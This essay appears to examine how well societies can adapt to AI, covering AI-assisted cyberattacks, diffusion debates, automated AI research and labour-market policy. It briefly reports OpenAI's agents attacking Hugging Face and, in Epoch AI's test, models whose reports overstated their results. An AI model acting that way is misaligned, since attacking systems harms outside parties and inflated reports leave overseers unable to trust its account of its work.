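Hardly anyone could have known how long the buffer would be. In July, the month before GLM-5.3 came out, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* cited Anthropic's expectation that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also quoted Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, who said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks.

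Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair. Publishing the repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply produce attacks on the Firefox browser from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Software companies could once leave a gap between publishing a repair and delivering it without much risk. Now the time needed for defence includes the time it takes to deliver the repair.

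The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools designed to test network security with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Those who bought resold access didn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, so defenders may have less time than the lag of six to seven months suggests.

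Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the country's privacy regulator. According to *Double Trouble*, the regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year.

The Japanese regulator called these numbers preliminary. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many. One attack can also produce many reports. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes an attack on one cloud company in early October that cut off services to 495 companies and local authorities. If even some of them filed reports, the October figure overstates the rise in separate attacks.

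The British evidence is clearer about why the attacks worked. Attackers got in through weak passwords and carelessly exposed systems, which an automated tool can now find in minutes. The NCSC found that they were not exploiting new flaws, and UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that they were not even relying on known flaws that organisations had failed to repair. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blamed "years of technical debt and the failure to implement even basic cyber protections" in an annual report covered by ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Technical debt is the work an organisation stores up by putting off improvements to its systems.

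The defences were decades old, so it would be wrong to conclude that a six-month buffer was too short for them. The warnings also came in time. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on poorly maintained systems. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly called on organisations to prepare. In the cycle described by Bernardi and colleagues, the first two parts went well and the third did not. A longer buffer would have helped only those organisations that were going to use the extra time.

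Many small firms had been able to neglect security because nobody bothered to attack them. AI reduces the effort an attack takes, so even small targets become worth attacking. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* describes a Japanese market survey which found that leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, while leaks at firms with more than 1,000 rose by a third. Small firms also tend to have the fewest people to fix the problems.

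None of this shows how much worse the autumn would have been without the early work on Mythos. As in the phishing example, harm can rise while defences improve. Those 10,000 flaws were in important software, and the attackers the NCSC describes were getting in by easier routes. That could be because the harder routes were closing, or because attackers hadn't needed them yet.

### Measuring resilience

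If some places adapt better than others, it would help to know which ones before an attack. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things about a country. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose it to harm, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers what it can use immediately after an attack, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists, and is closest to what Bernardi and colleagues mean by resilience.

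Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data about its readiness for cyber, chemical and biological attacks. A United Nations agency puts Australia in its highest tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The two measures cover different things, and the second seems more relevant to attackers who try weak passwords. Some of the other evidence was weak. For example, Gandhi and colleagues used a grade of B minus from Claude to compare Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents with NATO's standard.

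They acknowledge that the main problem is the lack of a baseline. They had no figures from other countries to compare with the fifteen per cent, which sounds alarming, and no agreed idea of how much would be enough. So they gave no overall score and only named things Australia could improve. Researchers could make progress by checking which of the proposed indicators would have predicted where the attacks of autumn 2026 did the most damage, and dropping the rest.

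### Loss of control and lasting harm

Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it. Toner also excludes it from her argument. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people, since nobody has experience with that problem.

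The exclusion also follows from how a buffer works. A buffer protects people because the developer has the capability first, keeps it under control, and can warn everyone else. If the developer's own system is the danger, the harm can begin on the first day, before the capability has spread, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Better security at companies like Hugging Face would still have helped, but the companies would have needed it before anyone had demonstrated the danger.

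Adaptation also helps less when a harm is permanent. A company can restore its files from a backup, but it can't make personal records private again once criminals have copied them. Without a remedy, only avoidance and defence can reduce the harm. In the phishing example, the expected loss would then be $125,000 instead of $62,500, which a company could absorb. But two or three attacks a year would still succeed despite its precautions. If those attacks were releases of an engineered virus, they would be catastrophic even if the average loss were low.

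Some changes are hard to reverse even though each step seems small. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a labour market disruption that a society could manage early on. If the society waits, the disruption may cause mass discontent and political instability, which are harder to deal with than the original job losses and weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

Several capabilities may also arrive close together. If a new one appears every four months and each takes a year to prepare for, a society has to work on three sets of defences at a time, often with the same specialists. Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

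## The argument that AI will spread slowly enough to adjust

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, think that delays in adopting AI will spread its economic effects over decades, however fast the models improve. Before a hospital can use a new model, for example, it has to find a product built on the model, connect it to patients' records, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff, whereas a criminal can start using the model on the day it comes out.

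By "normal" they don't mean minor. They compare AI to electricity, and Narayanan puts it on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They first made the argument in April 2025, and he restated it in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote in Seoul. It has three premises:

1. An AI capability changes the economy in four stages. Researchers develop it, companies build products on it, early adopters learn to use the products, and finally firms, professions and laws change to make the most of it.
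2. The last stage takes decades.
3. The obstacles in the last stage lie outside the laboratory, so better models do not remove them.

Narayanan concludes that nothing an AI company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

His main example is software engineering. Language models learned to write code, and companies turned that capability into a product, the coding agent. Early adopters mostly tried "vibe coding", describing a program and accepting what the AI writes, before they developed more careful methods. Narayanan says the fourth stage has hardly begun, even though software engineering took up AI sooner than most fields. He speculates that firms might eventually make their own software, tailored to each team, instead of buying it from software companies.

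AI could spread slowly on average and still leave some workers no time to adjust. A country would be in serious trouble if a tenth of its workers lost their jobs within three years, even if everyone else kept theirs. For people to have time to adjust, AI has to spread slowly in most occupations.

### The electrified factory

The historical evidence comes mainly from electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Factory owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which did not work well. As *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* explains, they had to give each machine its own motor. The machines no longer had to stand along the shaft, so owners could arrange them to suit the flow of materials and work. Narayanan says this way of running a factory took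 40 years to develop, because it also required new ways of training, hiring and dismissing workers, and new labour laws. He thinks companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for employees are repeating the factory owners' mistake.

Electricity shows that a very useful technology can take decades to pay off, but it is only one case. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good one, because it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from computers. He would give equal weight to two productivity booms. The one after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, and the one from information technology ended disappointingly early. If productivity can surge without a radical new technology and stall soon after one arrives, the 40 years that factories took to benefit from electricity are a weak guide to how long AI will take.

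Unlike an electric motor, which could not work in a steam-age factory as a steam engine did, an AI agent can use the same email, files and software as the person it replaces. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), reports that the best system completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. AI still failed at about five projects in six, so Narayanan was right that it was not yet a drop-in replacement. But better models can remove that obstacle, and a customer who buys finished drawings does not have to reorganise anything to buy them from an AI.

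Unlike electricity, which could not help anyone redesign a factory, AI can help firms reorganise to use it. It can write the software that connects a firm's old systems and teach employees how to use the new ones. Some firms will not need to reorganise, because their founders will have built them around AI. If those firms take customers from older rivals, an industry can change faster than the typical company in it.

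Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that many delays have little to do with how much work a change takes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious, because modernising it depends on getting institutions to agree. Clinical trials, another of Narayanan's examples, often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and patients' bodies respond no faster to a drug designed by AI.

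So AI will probably shorten the time spent on work, but not the time spent waiting for permission, agreement or biological processes. If so, "decades" is a reasonable guess for hospitals, courts and airlines, but a much less safe one for illustration, marketing or software, where a business can change suppliers without anyone's approval.

### A billion users

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can be spreading slowly even though more than a billion people use it four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, and most of them may ignore it or use it for something trivial. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% to 12% in a year.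 In 2025 slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5%.

Some of this evidence no longer holds up well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months but only 200 million a year later. They were right that two months of growth had proved little, but the slowdown did not last. Their most striking figure was for "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Then OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Use had been low largely because people didn't bother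 to pick these models from a menu, rather than because human habits are slow to change.

Coding agents have spread fastest at the companies that make them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the figure for the median researcher at $2,400 by October. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months.

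This shows how fast AI can spread when there are almost no barriers. OpenAI's researchers are experts in the product, work for the company that makes it, and need no regulator's approval to use it. The dollar figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much more they achieved.

Economy-wide figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI had already transformed most workplaces, the rise should have been larger. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) examines whether AI is a normal technology. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports that Thompson was persuaded about jobs because growth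 was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. He was not persuaded about the dangers of misuse.

But low productivity growth doesn't show how long the delay will last. Output per hour would look much the same today whether AI was going to take 40 years to transform the economy or was going to take five and most firms were still in the first year.

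Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI is harder on individuals than earlier technologies were, even if it changes the economy slowly. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it, as computers became cheaper and websites more numerous. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and hear that they will fall behind if they don't.

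### Why firms hesitate

Narayanan wondered whether the AI industry is missing something understood by people who use AI less than they could. They most often complain that it is unreliable. An Air Canada chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay. An employer in that position needs to know how often an AI agent is right and whether it will keep answering the same question correctly.

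Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study on which Narayanan also worked, tried to measure this. They divided reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, technical faults and changes in how data is laid out.
- Predictability, which the keynote calls calibration: whether its confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is right.
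- Operational safety: whether it breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it does.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-4 Turbo was among the oldest and GPT-5.5 among the newest. The agents did 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. They did each task five times in its original form. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%.

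Narayanan told the conference that accuracy rose sharply over those two years, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Newer models were better at judging how confident to be and broke fewer rules, but they were hardly more consistent.

The way the researchers scored consistency makes this less damning than it sounds. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is:

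Consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Two agents that are both right 70% of the time can get very different scores. One that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1 on every task, while one with a 70% chance of success at each task scores only 0.16. The difference matters to an employer, who could give the first agent the tasks it is good at but would struggle to use the second at all.

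But an agent that always fails at a task also scores 1. A better model that succeeds at that task four times out of five scores only 0.36, although any employer would prefer it. This may partly explain why the small models were often as consistent as the large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

Another reason the overall score had limited room to rise is that most models already coped nearly as well as possible with technical faults and changed formats. These two measures make up two-ninths of the score. So the study is good evidence that agents were still unpredictable in mid-2026, but weaker evidence that dependability lags far behind capability. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each, and they acknowledge that other set-ups could give different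 results.

Unreliability matters much less when a person checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably at one task in ten can be a useful assistant, but it shouldn't manage a company's accounts unsupervised. Narayanan says that for now an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three. He therefore expects firms to have more success with AI that collaborates with people than with AI that replaces them. But unreliability doesn't fit his third premise very well. He lists reliability among the barriers that no laboratory will solve, yet Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers design agents for it.

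### The exception for self-improvement

Kapoor and Narayanan write in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind occurs. He also argued that self-improvement would not by itself put people out of work. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which implies another.

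Narayanan can say both things because "self-improvement" covers a wide range. At one extreme, an AI tries thousands of small changes to its own training and keeps those that help. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", a more elaborate version of something software has done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. This second kind is the real exception, since the first could happen without a noticeable effect on the economy.

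*AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, describes superintelligence emerging in a research laboratory in relative isolation from the rest of the world, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers can get only so far before they need to learn from people using the technology. If they are right, slow diffusion also slows the growth of capability, but if *AI 2027* is right, capability can grow quickly before most firms have adopted the technology.

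Scott Alexander, one of those authors, replied to the essay and was surprised that it barely mentioned self-improvement. He also challenged the idea that people are already close to the limit at many tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander saw no reason why evolution on the African savannah should have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the comparison should be with teams of experts who have training and good tools. It is a pity the exchange stopped there, because both sides could test the prediction about forecasting.

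### What happens when AI does AI research

The companies report rapid progress. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By its own estimate, agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

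OpenAI also said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page document on the models' capabilities and risks does not mention this.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the thinking AI does. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic has said people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. The two companies may be counting different things. In early 2026, Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the automation of AI research was unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event and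 would happen almost entirely out of public view. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's exception could begin without anyone outside the companies knowing.

Independent tests have produced weaker results. Kirgis, Narayanan and colleagues took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

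The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the human researchers' own. But they dropped promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Neither agent spent half its budget. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

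This is a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are known for doubting that self-improvement will be explosive, and they recruited collaborators who don't all share that view. The larger problem is that the agents worked for six days without human guidance, which AI companies could provide. A researcher who checked their work each morning might have told them to use better data and try again. The study shows that AI could not replace researchers in the summer of 2026, but it reveals much less about how far AI could speed them up.

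In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

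Even good automated researchers might not speed up progress much. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research*, invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does half of the work of research 100 times faster, the whole process goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 99% of the work by the same amount, research goes about 50 times faster. The overall gain depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up, which neither the companies nor their critics have measured well. That part may not involve people. OpenAI names computing power as a possible constraint, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect others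 that nobody has noticed because they are not yet slowing anything down.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam tried to estimate the strength of the whole self-improvement loop. He concluded that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that the question matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. That prospect is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They make an exception for a sudden break, but ordinary rapid progress could produce equally capable AI a few years later, while their fourth stage was still under way.

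### Creativity and the mathematical results

In his keynote, Narayanan gave another reason to expect that research will still need people. He called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task" and said that AI does much better when its answers can be checked. He suggested that people build their ideas from a few very general concepts and can rework those concepts while thinking about a problem, which is why it helps to sleep on it. He said that today's AI systems cannot do this. He presented these as hypotheses that needed testing.

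A test soon came in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. It did so by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A computer check in Lean confirmed the main result.

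Proofs can be checked, so Narayanan never ruled these results out. But generations of mathematicians have known exactly what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how to find one. If a checkable problem can still require a new idea, then some creative work can be verified, and AI's strength at checkable tasks may take it further than he expected.

What this means for AI research is less clear. Epoch AI's task also had a measurable answer, but the models still did badly at it. They may have been weaker than the models behind the mathematical results. Another possible explanation is that checking a step in a proof takes very little computing, while testing a new training method means training a model, so an AI can make far fewer wrong guesses. If the computing needed for each test is the obstacle, cheaper computing and better small-scale experiments would help AI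 do research even if it became no more creative.

Other parts of research have no such test. An agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide whether its evidence was good enough, which neither Lean nor a benchmark could check. Narayanan and Kapoor say they need to find out how far AI can advance through checkable tasks alone. They expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not explosive progress.

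People who expected AI to spread slowly used to tell the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. With less than a month to go, this is about right for American productivity and unemployment, but wrong for mathematics, where AI has settled questions that people had worked on for generations, and for the Japanese companies whose customers' data leaked this autumn.

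## Whether past adjustments show that people will adjust again

In his essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman expected technological progress to keep accelerating but still thought people would cope, because they are "capable of adapting to almost anything".

He relies on four claims: earlier technologies destroyed whole occupations; people then found new things to do and want; AI is similar enough to those technologies for the same to happen again; and the world will get richer so quickly that people can seriously consider policies they never could before.

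People can adapt to something without doing well out of it, as they have with wars and famines. Past adjustments are reassuring only if the people whose work disappeared ended up with a decent living and something worth doing.

### British wages from 1780 to 1900

Altman's example is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, which supports him in the very long run. In 1801, 36% of British workers were in agriculture. Today about 1% are, and the rest work in other jobs.

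But workers waited a long time to share in the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' pause* (2009), compared output per worker with the real wage, which measures what people's pay can buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions came into use, real wages did not grow at all. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845.

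From 1840 to 1900, wages began to catch up with output per worker, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%. Labour's share of national income, which had fallen from about 60% to about half, returned to its old level. Real wages grew two and a half times over the whole 120 years, which supports the optimistic view that industrialisation made workers much better off. But someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 when wages began to catch up.

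Economists disagree about the size of the pause. Gregory Clark thinks wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen estimates, so workers gained more than their employers did. Allen finds neither Clark's wage estimates nor his output estimates convincing. Newer estimates of output still show wages lagging behind, but by less.

For AI, the cause of the pause in wage growth matters more than its size. Allen argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital, and therefore profits. Owners invested those profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. But wages rose because the new factories needed workers, so more investment might not raise them if AI and robots could staff the factories. *When Did Growth Begin* instead attributes the low wages to rapid population growth. That explanation is no more comforting, because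 a company that runs a million copies of an AI agent has added something like a million workers to the labour market for the tasks the agent can do.

### Who recovers

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, examines American towns whose factories had to compete with Chinese imports. It finds that the shock had levelled off by 2010 but was still reducing employment rates and income per head in the most exposed areas in 2019.

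*Places versus People* (2025), a later study by the same three economists and two colleagues, found that the number of jobs in these areas more than recovered after 2010. But the new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, and they went largely to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived and to immigrants taking their first American job. Few former factory workers moved into them, so many of the people who had lost out did not share in the recovery.

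Studies of mass layoffs have found the same kind of lasting damage. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who had lost jobs at struggling firms, and found that six years later they were still earning about a quarter less than they otherwise would have. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) added up the earnings lost over 20 years by American men who had held their jobs for at least three years before a mass layoff. These men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they lost their jobs, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

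A country adjusts largely through its young people, who go into different work from their parents. Altman partly recognises this. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the young are "the best at adapting" and that he worries more about older workers.

### Whether AI is similar enough

If people work for 40 years, about one worker in 40 retires each year. An occupation can therefore shrink by around a quarter in ten years without anyone losing a job, if employers stop hiring. If it shrinks faster, mid-career workers have to leave, and they are the ones who tend not to recover. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform most workplaces, retirement could absorb much of the change, though not in fields such as illustration, where AI may spread much faster.

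The number of occupations affected matters as well as the speed of change. Losing a job costs about twice as much when unemployment is high, and a technology that affects many occupations at once could itself cause high unemployment. So if ten times as many people lost their jobs, the total harm could be well over ten times as great. On the other hand, Chinese imports did such lasting damage partly because they hit areas that specialised in a few industries. Many office workers live in large cities with a wide range of employers, so AI might harm them less, at least while some of those employers are still hiring.

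AI could also make it harder for societies to adjust as they did before. If young people are the ones who move into new work, they need employers who will hire beginners, and Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI threatened entry-level office jobs. Studies disagree about whether AI is already reducing employment among young people.

Undergraduate enrolment in computing at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, even though total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard. Over two years, undergraduate computing programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. If they are right, the people best placed to adapt are doing so quickly. But a student who gives up computing in 2026 has to guess what AI will still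 be unable to do in 2030, whereas the children of farm labourers could see that factories were hiring.

That guess is the main reason to doubt the comparison with earlier technologies. A power loom could replace a weaver, but it could not do a new job such as railway clerk. AI can be useful in a new occupation as soon as it exists, and sometimes people will need longer to train for it than AI does. Zvi makes this objection to Altman, and past episodes cannot answer it, because no earlier machine could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

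In *The Eternal Complement*, an October essay in OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* series, Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski argue that ideas are worth little without laboratories, supply chains, funding and officials to carry them out (Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI员工长文*, 2026). The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, needed more than 300 organisations from 14 countries. If AI produces ideas faster than anyone can test them, there could be an enormous amount of practical work, and people might keep a comparative advantage in some of it. This is a plausible account of where work will be plentiful, but it is less convincing about who will do it, since the essay allows that AI may also become better than people at coordinating resources.

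### What OpenAI proposes

Altman's remaining claim is that growing wealth will pay for the transition. Britain was also getting richer during Engels' pause, but for decades most of the gain went to the owners of capital. A society that can afford to compensate the people who lose out may still not do so. OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, suggests how a society might compensate them.

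OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory", and by June it had received more than 400 responses. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* described the paper as more visionary and comprehensive than anything public authorities had produced. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, called it marketing copy presented as policy. He pointed out that it recommends audits and incident reporting, which OpenAI had opposed when a Californian bill would have required them. That is a good reason to doubt that the company will lobby hard for its ideas, but the ideas could still be good.

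Some of OpenAI's proposals would help people who lose their jobs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026) explains that benefits would be portable, so workers would keep them when changing employer. This matters in the United States, where losing a job often means losing health insurance. In a disruption, support including more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers would start automatically, without a new law. The Decoder adds that this support would end once conditions stabilised.

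The automatic trigger is a sensible idea, but much depends on what sets it off. A national unemployment rate can stay low while one occupation collapses, so the government would have to watch particular occupations and places. The end date is a bigger problem, because a labour market can look stable long before displaced workers have recovered. The workers in Pennsylvania were still losing money six years later.

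Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes* describes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay in which workers' output must not fall. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 32 must therefore produce 25% more per hour. If output per hour grew at the recent American rate of 2.1% a year, that would take almost 11 years, and workers would get no rise in real pay in the meantime. Firms where AI raises output much faster could do it sooner.

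Care workers would be among the last to get a shorter working week, because frail patients would still need as much of their time. Yet OpenAI hopes that people who lose their jobs to AI will find work in child care, elder care and health care. Shortening the week in these fields would mean hiring more staff, which would create jobs, but someone would have to pay for them.

### Taxes and the wealth fund

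OpenAI wants higher taxes on capital gains for the richest, on companies' sustained returns from AI, and on automated labour. Its reason is that American pensions and health programmes depend heavily on payroll taxes, so they lose revenue if income moves from workers to owners.

Labour's share of income is already falling. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output, in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. The year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman had acknowledged a drastic shift in the balance between labour and capital. This does not prove that AI is responsible, and Altman himself complained that almost every company making layoffs blames AI "whether or not it really is about AI". Workers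 can also receive a smaller share of a growing economy and still be better off. But if AI does more of the work, its owners will probably receive more of the income, so taxes on capital are the obvious way to raise the money. A tax on automated labour would be harder to write, because the law would have to define which software counts, including ordinary tools such as spreadsheets.

The most ambitious idea is the public wealth fund, which would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI. The paper does not specify where the money would come from. Policymakers and AI companies are to work out together "how to best seed the fund", as quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea*.

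One possible answer is to give the government part of OpenAI. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about this in July. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American. Altman wants other companies to do the same. In The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, Steven Hill estimates that matching stakes from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would bring the total to around $800 billion. He describes a plan to sell the shares over ten years, which would give each American roughly $235 a year if the shares did not grow in value.

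Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, has proposed taking half of AI companies' shares instead of a twentieth. His bill, described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), would pay dividends to the public and fund needs such as housing. If it covered the six companies in Hill's estimate and did not depress their share prices, the fund would hold about $8 trillion.

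| | 5% of six companies | 50% of six companies |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| Annual payout, if the fund paid out 4% a year | $32 billion | $320 billion |
| Payout per American | about $95 | about $940 |
| Payout as a share of US earnings | 0.3% | 2.7% |

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). Even a sovereign wealth fund that owned half of the leading AI companies would replace less than 3% of that. It would pay each person about as much as Alaska pays each resident from its oil and mining fund, which is welcome but not enough to live on.

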